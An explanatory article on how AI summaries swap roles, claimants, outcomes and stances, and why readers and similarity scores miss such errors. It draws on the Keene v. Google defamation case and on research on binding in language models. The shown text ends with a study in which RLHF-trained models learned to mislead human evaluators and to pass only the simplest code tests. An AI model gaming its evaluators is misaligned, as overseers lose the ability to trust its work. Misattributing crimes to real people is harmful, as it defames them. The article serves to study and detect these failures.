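# Detecting swapped roles and reversed positions in fluent AI-generated text

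## What role and stance inversions are

An inversion is an error in which a language model summarizing a document uses only what the document contains but attaches it to the wrong party or reverses it. For example, the summary might say that the defendant sued, attribute one speaker's denial to another, report that a rejected argument succeeded, or describe an opponent of a policy as a supporter. Inversions are hard to catch because the faulty sentence tends to read as smoothly as the correct one would, and its names, places and events all appear in the source. Anyone who checks machine-written text, or evaluates software that does, therefore has to look at how the source connects those names and events.

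### Keene v. Google

A defamation suit now before a federal court in Illinois concerns sentences that look much like an inversion. The plaintiff, James Keene, is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. According to the court's summary, quoted by the law professor Eugene Volokh in his Reason post *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as a prison informant for the FBI, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer named Larry Hall. Keene left prison with a clean record while Hall remained there, and Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

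Keene alleges that between May 24 and June 27, 2025, at least four AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results, made false statements about him. Three appeared in a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth". One described him as serving life without parole "for multiple convictions", another as serving that sentence "for the murders of three women", and the third as having been convicted of drug trafficking. A search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" returned an Overview that described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page, which Keene says contained none of these false statements.

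These claims are still allegations. On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let the suit go forward on three of the four Overviews, excluding the one about drug trafficking. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish what Google's system displayed. Google had argued that a disclaimer accompanies every Overview and that users could check the linked page. The judge answered that the parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared, and that many ordinary users would not read further without a reason to doubt the summary. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), it alleges that Google apologized privately and attributed the statements to "an unknown error" of its AI platform. Google had not answered the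 amended complaint when that report was published on October 15.

The wording suggests that the system confused Keene with Hall. Cliffipedia's *Jimmy Keene*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, has a passage about Hall's failed appeal, his continued imprisonment and his confessions to more than twenty murders. The next sentence reads: "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." The amended complaint, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, attributes the same sentence, word for word, to an AI Overview about Keene. "He" refers to Hall in the article, but to Keene when the unchanged sentence answers a question about Keene. This also explains how Keene can be right that the article never made the claim, even though it contains those words.

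The match is strong evidence, but it is limited to wording, and no court has found that this is what happened. The date is also unclear, because the ruling places the Butner answer in the spring or early summer of 2025, while the amended complaint places it on June 15, 2026. The answer may have appeared more than once.

The sentence about the murders of three women fits the explanation less well, because it would still be wrong with Hall's name in place of Keene's. According to the passage on Hall, Hall confessed to more than twenty murders and received a life sentence for kidnapping. If the system did carry Hall's punishment over to Keene, it also made something up.

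*Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* describes another case of similar confusion, decided by a Munich court, involving the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When users searched for either name with the word "scam", an AI Overview answered that the company was known for dubious business practices. The court determined that nobody had accused these publishers of misconduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies that were under suspicion. It held Google responsible and ordered the statements removed. The error was an inversion if the pages behind the summary discussed both the publishers and the suspected companies, because the system then moved an accusation from those companies to the publishers. If the publishers' names came only from the search box, the summary just had the wrong company.

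### Four inversions and their neighbors

A role inversion keeps the participants in an event but swaps their roles, so that the plaintiff becomes the defendant. A claimant swap attributes a statement, denial or accusation to the wrong person or body. "Claimant" here means whoever makes the claim, not necessarily the party who brings a lawsuit. An outcome inversion reverses how something ended, as when a summary reports a rejected claim as accepted. A stance inversion reports the opposite of someone's position on a question.

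The Butner sentence comes closest to a role inversion, but it is one-sided. The answer puts the story's informant in the convict's place without making the convict an informant. Real errors often fit the category imperfectly like this, and the label matters less than noticing that a fact about one participant has been attributed to another.

Three other kinds of error are closely related to inversions, and Keene's suit illustrates two of them. The amended complaint alleges that an Overview of September 28, 2026 described his old sentence as being for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never faced a weapons charge. If he is right, the weapons are an invented fact, and an accurate account of his case would not mention them. The Overview about drug trafficking looks more like an omission. Keene did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy, but a reader of that Overview would not learn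 that his conviction no longer stands.

A simple wrong-name error brings in someone who had no part in the events. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT said that a lawsuit accused a man who was not a party to it. ChatGPT gave this output to a journalist who, according to Reason, had asked for a summary of a legal document. A list of the names in the document would have exposed the error, because the man's name would not have been on it.

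No such list exposes an inversion, because the parts are genuine and only their arrangement is wrong. Searches of the article on Keene for "life sentence", "without parole" and "Butner" all succeed. Outcome and stance inversions can introduce a new word, such as "backed" where the source had "opposed", but the new word fits the subject and so doesn't stand out.

A rough way to tell an inversion from an invention is to try undoing the error. If the life sentence in Butner is given back to Hall, the claim agrees with the article again. No such swap fixes the weapons conspiracy, because the weapons charge belongs to no one else in the article. The sentence about three women can't be fixed this way either, so it is at best a mixture of inversion and invention. An inverted outcome or position can be undone by restoring a "not" or replacing a verb with its opposite.

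### Five concepts the checks rely on

Faithfulness, also called factual consistency, is agreement between a generated text and its source, whether or not the source is true. A summary that silently corrects a mistake in a Wikipedia article is therefore unfaithful, even though the correction is true. Checking for inversions is a check of faithfulness, which is a narrower job than checking facts against the world.

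Fluency is how well a text reads, including its grammar, flow and natural phrasing. It doesn't indicate whether the text correctly reports who did what. Fluency-based oversight means approving or scoring a text by how well it reads, or by how much it resembles the source, without checking each relation against the source. This kind of oversight easily misses inversions, because of both how people read and how scoring methods work.

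Semantic roles are the parts that participants play in an event, regardless of how the sentence is structured. The two most important are the agent, who performs the action, and the patient, the one it is done to. Keene is the agent in both "Keene deceived Hall" and "Hall was deceived by Keene", although he is the grammatical subject only in the first. Semantic role labeling software marks these roles for each verb, along with details such as when and where the event happened.

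Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Larry Hall", "the suspected killer" and "he". Coreference resolution means identifying which expressions have the same referent. If the account above is right, the Butner error is a coreference failure, in which the sentence was kept but the link between its pronoun and the person it referred to was lost.

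A source entails a statement when anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. The passage about Hall entails that Hall is in prison, but not that Keene is. An entailment check tests for this relation, and much of the literature calls the task natural language inference.

### One short story, five sentences

To compare different checks it helps to try them on the same errors. The following invented court story, four sentences long, will serve for that:

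> The tenants' union sued Halden Properties. Halden denied owing any deposits. The court did not accept the denial. Councillor Ruiz, who had opposed the rent cap, criticised the ruling.

Suppose a model has summarized it and produced four faulty sentences, one for each inversion.

| Inversion | Faulty sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." | The two parties trade places; the six words are the same |
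| Claimant | "The union denied owing any deposits." | The denial passes from Halden to the union |
| Outcome | "The court accepted the denial." | The negation disappears |
| Stance | "Councillor Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap, criticised the ruling." | "Opposed" becomes "backed" |

A fifth sentence is correct and acts as a control: "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union."

The control is there because it looks like the role inversion. Both sentences open with "Halden Properties" and close with "the tenants' union", and they differ only in the words "was" and "by", which determine who is the agent. In the control, as in the source, the union sues Halden.

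In another faulty sentence, "owing" has no subject of its own, so readers supply the subject of "denied". Changing that subject to the union therefore misstates both who made the denial and who allegedly owes the money. Tenants who were presumably trying to recover deposits now appear to be accused of holding them.

The story reports that the court did not accept Halden's denial, but it leaves open whether the union won its suit or the court ordered any payment. A summary ending "The union won" would therefore go beyond the source, and a checker would be right to question it. It would not be an outcome inversion, though, because the story does not report that the union lost.

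In the story, Councillor Ruiz opposed the rent cap and later opposed the ruling. The faulty sentence reverses only the earlier position. Its main clause is accurate, and the error sits in a subordinate clause about the past, where a reader interested in the reaction to the ruling has little reason to slow down. The reader can't work out the right answer from the rest of the sentence either, because the dispute is about deposits, and someone could support a rent cap and still dislike what the court decided about deposits.

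A check should flag the four faulty sentences and pass the control. It should flag any sentence the source does not support, even if the source does not contradict it. Parties to a lawsuit sometimes sue each other, so the story does not rule out that Halden also sued the union, or that the union issued its own denial. But the story reports neither, so a summary should not report them. The story does contradict the sentence in which the court accepts the denial. A checker that flagged only contradictions could catch that sentence and miss the role inversion.

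Simple strategies fail. A checker that flags everything gets four of the five sentences right, but it would also reject every correct summary. A checker that flags any sentence naming the parties in a different order from the source gets only one right. It catches the role inversion but misses the other three errors and wrongly rejects the control, which also changes the order.

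## Why models swap roles while the prose stays smooth

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the source, the instructions and the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. Ordinarily, no separate step compares the finished sentence with the source.

Suppose a model is summarizing the invented court story and reaches the lawsuit. A correct sentence could open with either party, "the tenants' union" or "Halden Properties". If it opens with "Halden Properties", the next word should be "was", as in "was sued by the tenants' union". But "sued" is just as grammatical there and just as plausible in a story about a lawsuit. Only the fact that Halden was the one sued in the source favors "was". When that fact has too little influence on the probabilities,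 "sued" can become the more likely word. The model then completes the sentence with "the tenants' union", the obvious party for Halden to have sued, and the sentence reads smoothly because each word fits the ones before it.

Training may leave a model with only a weak link between each party and its role. Models learn by predicting the next token, and knowing who did what improves that prediction at only a few points in a text. In an article about a rent dispute, for example, "court", "deposits" and "ruling" are good guesses whether the landlord or the tenant sued.

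### The same words or the same event

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined whether word prediction alone teaches a model to register roles. They wrote four variants of each of 94 short sentences.

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Who saved whom | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | Same | Active, near-synonyms |
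| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same | Passive, same nouns and verb |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Reversed | Active, same nouns and verb |
| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | Reversed | Passive, near-synonyms |

The key comparison is between "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the lawyer as the rescuer, and "The author saved the lawyer", which swaps the roles. The court story contrasts its correct control sentence with its role inversion in the same way.

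The four models were BERT and GPT-2 Small, with a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Denning and colleagues took the list at one token that can reflect the whole sentence, usually the final full stop, and standardized each number against its typical values in a large collection of text. They then measured how close two sentences were by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

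In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence describing the same event. For a randomly chosen set of sentences, the estimated chance of seeing this effect was between 95 and 100 percent in BERT and between 77 and 91 percent in Llama 2, the lowest of the four models.

People showed the opposite pattern. Without being told to attend to roles, 120 participants rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). They rated the passive sentence as much closer to the original than the reversed one. They rated the reversed sentence as no more similar to the original than the variant that changed the roles, grammar and words all at once.

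A high similarity score does not prove that a model has failed to represent who did what to whom. "The author saved the lawyer" uses exactly the same words as "The lawyer saved the author", while the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" adds "was" and "by", which may partly explain the result. The long lists of numbers that represent two sentences can also be close overall and still differ in the few places that record who saved whom.

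Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to search for role information anywhere in the hidden states. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a simple classifier to decide, from the hidden states of two sentences, whether the giver and receiver were the same in both. The classifier was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, and they repeated this for every possible choice of two. Many layers did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but mostly stayed below 60 percent. The best layer, in GPT-2, scored anywhere from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the constructions in the test, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of particular sentence patterns.

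The attention heads gave a different result. An attention head is a component that sets how much each word draws on the others as the model processes a sentence. The classifier reached 79 percent using only the weights from one head in BERT's eleventh layer. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the receiver in most of the constructions. As a rough comparison, about 70 percent of the human participants rated matching pairs as more similar than reversed ones. The researchers could run this test only on BERT because the method needs a model in which words can draw on both earlier and later words.

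BERT, then, does extract roles, though they have little effect on its overall representation of a sentence. It is unclear how much this tells us about current systems, because the models studied are small and older and had no preference training, the further training on human judgments of answers that chat assistants normally receive. Denning and colleagues also studied only the models' internal states and never asked them to write or answer anything.

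The way a model is tested can completely change the result. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a dispute over how well models match verbs to their subjects in nested sentences. One group found that versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell below chance when three extra words separated an embedded subject from its verb. A later study gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla two worked examples first, and it beat human participants on almost all the nested sentences. Matching "keys" with "are" is easier than working out who did what, but the dispute is a good reason not to assume that results from small, unprompted models hold for large, prompted ones.

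### When the likely event replaces the real one

A model can often get roles right without grammar, using only general knowledge such as that dogs chase cats and doctors prescribe medicine. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, which tests what happens when that knowledge doesn't help. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure but swap the participants' actions, so that mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail.

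The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent at depth one to between 24 and 52 percent at depth six. The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at the first two depths. From depth three they did better on plausible ones, and the average advantage grew to more than 9 percentage points at depth six.

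The paper reports a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Claude's figure is the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type, and is much larger than Claude's typical loss. Averaging the results in the paper's table gives a difference of only about 8 points. But the effect is very large on the questions that matter most here, which ask what a participant did or who did something to whom. The table below gives Claude's accuracy on these questions, in percent, with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

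| Depth | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

At depth six, reasoning shrank Claude's gap from 38 points to less than 3. Gemini and DeepSeek also improved with reasoning, but they gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Plausibility influenced some of the written reasoning. In one sentence a bicycle "orbited", but Gemini's reasoning settled on "cycled around" because that made sense for a bicycle. In another case, Gemini declined to name who had read a mailman his rights, although in the sentence it was the teacher. Reasoning also introduced errors in the simple task of counting the participants, where DeepSeek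 and Claude sometimes reached the right number and then changed it to a wrong one.

Plausibility had the opposite effect on one type of causal question. When asked for the consequence of a participant's involvement, the models averaged 20.4 percent on implausible sentences and 14.8 percent on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the chain of events in the sentence. That may be right, but both scores are so low that the difference is weak evidence for it.

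CenterBench's implausible sentences use different nouns from its plausible ones and some odd verbs, such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", so the gap between the two reflects unfamiliar wording as well as unlikely events. The researchers accept this, arguing that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. The benchmark also includes sentences nested six deep, which are very rare in real documents.

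Ordinary sentences can show the same pull when a model has a second task. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and then asked who did what. When GPT-4o also had to solve the sums, its accuracy on implausible sentences dropped in four of six constructions. Accuracy also fell for the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini but stayed close to 100 percent. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did worse even when they only had to ignore the sums. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models were weaker on some constructions, including passives and sentences about giving or buying something for someone. Those sentences depend on small words such as "was", "by" and "to", as the court story's control sentence does.

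A model that assigns roles by plausibility will be right whenever the likely event is the one that happened. Suppose its training text contains many more landlords suing tenants than tenants suing landlords. If the model habitually made the landlord the one who sues, it would be right about most housing cases, and a test built from typical cases would hardly reveal the habit. It would get the Halden story wrong, because there the tenants sued. Its version would have the same two parties and the same verb as the real event, with the roles swapped. Such errors should therefore be most common with surprising events, which are often the reason someone wrote the document. The same reliance on plausibility could turn an unexpected supporter of a policy into an opponent, although a lost "not" or a dropped hedge can do that too.

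*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives an example of background knowledge displacing the source. Models had to turn small sets of facts, some of them deliberately false, into sentences. One input gave "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria. The model left this out and described the real Austria instead. The study counts role inversions as a separate category of error, called "reversed relation".

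### How a model ties a name to a fact

When a document lists several people who could each have said or done the same things, the model can't rely on plausibility to work out who said or did what. It has to keep track of which fact goes with which name, a task researchers call binding.

An influential paper by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), proposes that a model attaches an abstract tag, or binding ID, to each name and the same tag to the fact that belongs with it. To answer a question about a name, the model retrieves the fact with the matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the model's internal activity for two facts, so that each took the other's place in the text. The model still paired each fact with its original name, as expected if it matches them by tag and not by position. On this account, a claimant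 swap happens when the model retrieves a statement with someone else's tag.

With longer lists the picture becomes more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?". They found three mechanisms working together:

- A positional mechanism notes that "pie" is in the second clause and returns the name in the second clause.
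- A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to retrieve its partner directly.
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer, set up earlier in the processing, that leads straight to the answer.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers copied the model's internal activity on a rearranged text into a run on the original, so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. With twenty pairs, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, though many of the other answers were near the position it indicated. When the researchers spread the pairs out with around 10,000 tokens of filler text, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

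If a model summarizing a hearing makes a mistake about the seventh of twelve witnesses, these results suggest that it is more likely to use details from the sixth or eighth than from the first. A reviewer could use that to decide where to look. It is still a guess, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues forced the mechanisms into conflict and did not count errors in ordinary summaries. When nothing interferes, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms usually make up for imprecise positional information.

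A model can also encode the right fact in a form it does not use. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of hidden states, could recover one character's trait from the hidden states at the words describing the next. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the hidden states at the words about Bob carry a trace of Alice's tallness. Replacing that trace affected the model's answers about who came after whom, but it had virtually no effect on answers about who was tall, because for those the model relied on the words about Alice.

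The researchers then tried sentences in which two people's actions share one object: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to complete statements such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, regularly answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."

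### Merging two sentences

Summaries tend to do the reverse of that repair. They take relations that the source states separately and pack them into one sentence, which creates a second opportunity to swap roles. The first two sentences of the court story are "The tenants' union sued Halden Properties" and "Halden denied owing any deposits". A model that joins them will avoid writing "Halden" twice in a row, and it has at least two smooth ways of doing so:

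> The tenants' union sued Halden Properties, which denied owing any deposits.
>
> The tenants' union sued Halden Properties and denied owing any deposits.

The version with "which" is correct. In the version with "and", both verbs share the subject "the tenants' union", so the sentence attributes Halden's denial to the union. This is the claimant swap from the earlier table, and the two versions differ only in that one word and a comma. A model can produce the swap just by dropping a repeated name and picking the wrong connecting word, without any misunderstanding of the lawsuit.

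A pronoun can also change its referent when a summary moves its sentence or removes the one before it. This probably happened to "he" in the Butner sentence about Larry Hall.

Merging sentences produces such errors reliably enough that *InFi-Check* (2026), a project on detailed fact-checking of model output, uses it to plant coreference errors in test data. This confirms that merging can cause an act or a statement to be attributed to the wrong person, but planted errors don't show how often models make the same mistake unprompted.

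### Missing or outweighed

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may never work out who did what, or it may work out the roles correctly and still produce the wrong word because word order, plausibility or a nearby name has more influence. A narrower question or a second pass is more likely to help if the model has already worked out the roles.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given eight made-up pairings of a noun with an action, followed by a stretch of random tokens, and was then asked for the action that went with one noun. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers checked whether a probe could still find the right action in its hidden state. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe's success rate was on average 19.6 percentage points above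 the 12.5 percent expected from picking one of the eight actions at random.

The hidden state therefore still held the right pairing in some of the trials the models got wrong. The researchers then pushed the hidden state toward whatever pairing the probe had read out, without giving the system the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average, and a push of the same size in a random direction fixed far fewer errors. This is good evidence that the surviving information can change the answer. But on average, the probe found the right pairing in only about a third of the failed trials.

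Information is more likely to be missing when the facts change partway through a text. In a version of the task where a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing, the probe did little better than guessing on the model's errors. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly followed objects as they moved between boxes and found that Llama 3.1 70B does not consistently encode the full arrangement in the hidden state of the final token. The information may still be available at earlier tokens, which the model can attend to. Still, an appeal that overturns a verdict has the same structure as these tasks, and a model may fail to register the final outcome at all.

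When a model swaps a role that the source states outright in a single sentence, the evidence suggests that the correct role is represented in the model but outweighed by other information. BERT's attention heads distinguished giver from receiver, although its hidden states barely reflected the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered most of the implausible roles once it could reason in writing. GPT-4o understood sentences on their own that it misread while doing arithmetic. However, none of these experiments involved writing a summary, and Claude may have worked out the roles only while reasoning.

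### Newer models

Some of these weaknesses have faded in newer models. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the sentences about Alice and Bob most consistently, while older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled. Within each model family, the more capable version always did better. Bogdan and Lindsey could not tell whether the newest models store both relations on one word or avoid the problem by spreading them over neighboring words. In the task from Ravulapalli and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B already gave the right answer 97.9 percent of the time. A current leading model may therefore handle a short sentence correctly even if GPT-2 or Llama 2 represented it poorly.

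In longer tasks, models can choose the right action and still apply it to the wrong person or thing. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that act through software tools, such as email and calendars. No model picked the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target. Models emailed the wrong person named Alex, or rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself. These results don't measure how often models swap roles, because some of the requests were ambiguous and choosing the wrong Alex is a wrong-name error.

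## Why readers and similarity scores approve inverted text

When a model swaps two parties because the swapped event is more likely, a person checking the summary can make the same mistake. Readers also rely on what usually happens, and they often stop analyzing a sentence once it makes sense. Scores that compare a summary with its source can rate the swapped sentence as a closer match than an accurate rewording, because a swap can keep every word of the original while a rewording has to change some.

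### Good-enough reading

In *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that people understand a sentence only as well as their next task requires, not as completely and accurately as many theories of language assume. In conversation, that task is usually to give a suitable reply. Listeners rarely have to prove that they understood who did what, so a vague or even wrong reading often does no harm. A reviewer asked whether a summary reads well has a similarly undemanding task.

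The best-known evidence comes from three experiments that Fernanda Ferreira published in 2003. College students listened to a sentence and then named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Some sentences put the agent first, as in "The dog bit the man" or "It was the dog that bit the man". Others put the patient first, as in "The man was bitten by the dog" or "It was the man that the dog bit". Each kind also had an implausible version in which the man bit the dog.

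| Sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent first, plausible or implausible | About 96% |
| Patient first, plausible | About 86% |
| Patient first, implausible | About 72% |

These figures come from Cutter, Paterson and Filik's *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*. They also report that the errors were systematic. People who misinterpreted "The dog was bitten by the man" said that the dog did the biting. Counting only ordinary actives and passives, *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* (Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues, 2019) puts Ferreira's overall results at 93.5 percent for actives and 81.5 percent for passives.

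Ferreira explained the pattern by two shortcuts. Listeners tend to take the first participant as the agent and to choose the event that is more likely in the real world. She concluded that word order had more influence than plausibility. Rare grammar does not seem to be the problem, because people had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", which is much rarer than the passive but puts the agent first.

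The control sentence in the court story, "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union", puts the patient first. A reviewer who took Halden as the agent would wrongly reject it. Worse, if the source used that passive sentence, the same reviewer could believe that Halden sued and approve the role inversion as accurate.

Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) replicated the 2003 result in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* and found a smaller effect. They played sentences such as "The angler was caught by the fish" and then showed a prompt such as "Catcher = fish?", which listeners answered yes or no. The 72 people analyzed were 88 percent accurate on plausible sentences and 79 percent on implausible ones, and 86 percent accurate on actives and 80 percent on passives. They scored only 88 percent on unrelated filler sentences, so some of their errors probably came from the task.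 The most striking part of the 2003 result, that sentences both passive and implausible were especially hard, was not statistically significant this time. The effects of plausibility and voice appeared only when the prompt asked about the agent.

Readers may also approve an implausible inversion because they mentally correct it. Ferreira and Patson give the example of a speaker who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar". Overlooking the error to recover what the speaker meant usually helps listeners. But if a landlord evicted a tenant and the roles are swapped in a summary, a reviewer who knows the facts may read the sentence as if it were correct. None of these experiments asked people to proofread, so how often this happens in a review is unknown.

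### Misread or misremembered

Psychologists disagree about when these errors arise. Ferreira argues that people sometimes misunderstand the sentence as they hear or read it. Her critics think people understand it correctly but make the error afterward, when they search their memory for the agent or the patient to answer a question.

Cutter and colleagues tested whether readers swap the roles in implausible sentences, without asking them who did what. They had 60 younger and 60 older adults read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant" and measured how long they spent on the next sentence. In one version the peasant then rode back to the countryside, and in the other the king rode back to his castle. Readers who had swapped the roles would find the king's ride sensible and the peasant's ride strange. The researchers compared these reading times with those after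 the agent-first wording, "It was the peasant that executed the king". The results suggested that both age groups understood the two wordings in the same way.

Cutter and colleagues review other studies with similar results. Bader and Meng (2018) asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were plausible, and accuracy was high even for implausible sentences that put the patient first. Gibson and colleagues (2013) asked ordinary comprehension questions, such as whether the girl kicked something, and found only 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points more errors on passives than on actives. The large effect appears mainly when the question asks directly for the agent or the patient.

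Paolazzi and colleagues measured both reading times and comprehension in each of four experiments. People read passives faster than actives in all four, which is hard to explain if passives are difficult to understand. But in most of the experiments, they made more errors on passives when asked about roles. In the fourth, the size of this difference in errors was related to verbal working memory, the capacity to hold words in mind while working with them.

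Christianson and colleagues, by contrast, have some evidence that at least some of these errors begin during comprehension. After each test sentence, their participants described an unrelated drawing. People tend to reuse grammar they have just heard, and participants did use more passives after plausible passive sentences. But they also used more after implausible active sentences such as "The fish caught the angler". The researchers take this as a sign that listeners had partly reworked the sentence's grammar to fit a more sensible event.

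Whichever explanation is right, people do worst on the kind of task that reviewing a summary involves. They must remember who did what in one text while reading another, and then answer a question about roles. In *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences*, Stella and Engelhardt (2022) made remembering harder by putting an arithmetic problem between each sentence and its question. Among their 100 participants, half of whom had dyslexia, those with lower working memory had particular difficulty with passive and implausible sentences. A reviewer who reads the source, answers an email and then opens the summary is in much the same position. Placing the relevant source sentence next to the summary should remove much of that burden.

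### Names that fit the story

Readers also miss a wrong name when it fits the subject. When asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the ark. Ferreira and Patson use this example, known as the Moses illusion, to show how shallow comprehension can be. People recognize a biblical figure and the story of the flood, but they don't check the name closely enough to notice the error. They make a similar mistake with the question "Where should the authorities bury the survivors?"

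The Moses illusion most closely resembles a claimant swap. In "The union denied owing any deposits", the union belongs to the dispute as naturally as Moses belongs to the Bible, so a reviewer who checks only whether the sentence is about the right lawsuit will find no error. The union is even harder to notice than Moses because it appears in the source, while Moses does not appear in the story of the ark.

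Nearby words can cause a related mistake. Ferreira and Patson describe a study in which readers slowed down at "tossed" in sentences such as "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team". The opposing team tossed the frisbee to the player, but "the player tossed a frisbee" makes sense by itself, and that reading seemed to interfere. A similar effect could hide the error in the merged sentence from the court story, "The tenants' union sued Halden Properties and denied owing any deposits". "Halden Properties" stands right before "and denied", so a reviewer who remembers that Halden made the denial may connect the two and miss the error.

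Ease of reading probably adds to the problem. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, for instance because they have seen it before. A reviewer who has just read the source will recognize the names and events in an inverted sentence. This familiarity suggests that the sentence is on the right topic, but it is easy to mistake for a sign that the sentence is accurate.

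### Training for approval

Models can also learn to produce wrong answers that people accept. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chat model so its answers receive higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook some kinds of error, training does little to remove them.

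Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks to measure how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators hired for this task were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the code. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before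 or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one with a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and the other with a reward based on earlier evaluations of arguments about these passages. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two simplest tests, which was similar to how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
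|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

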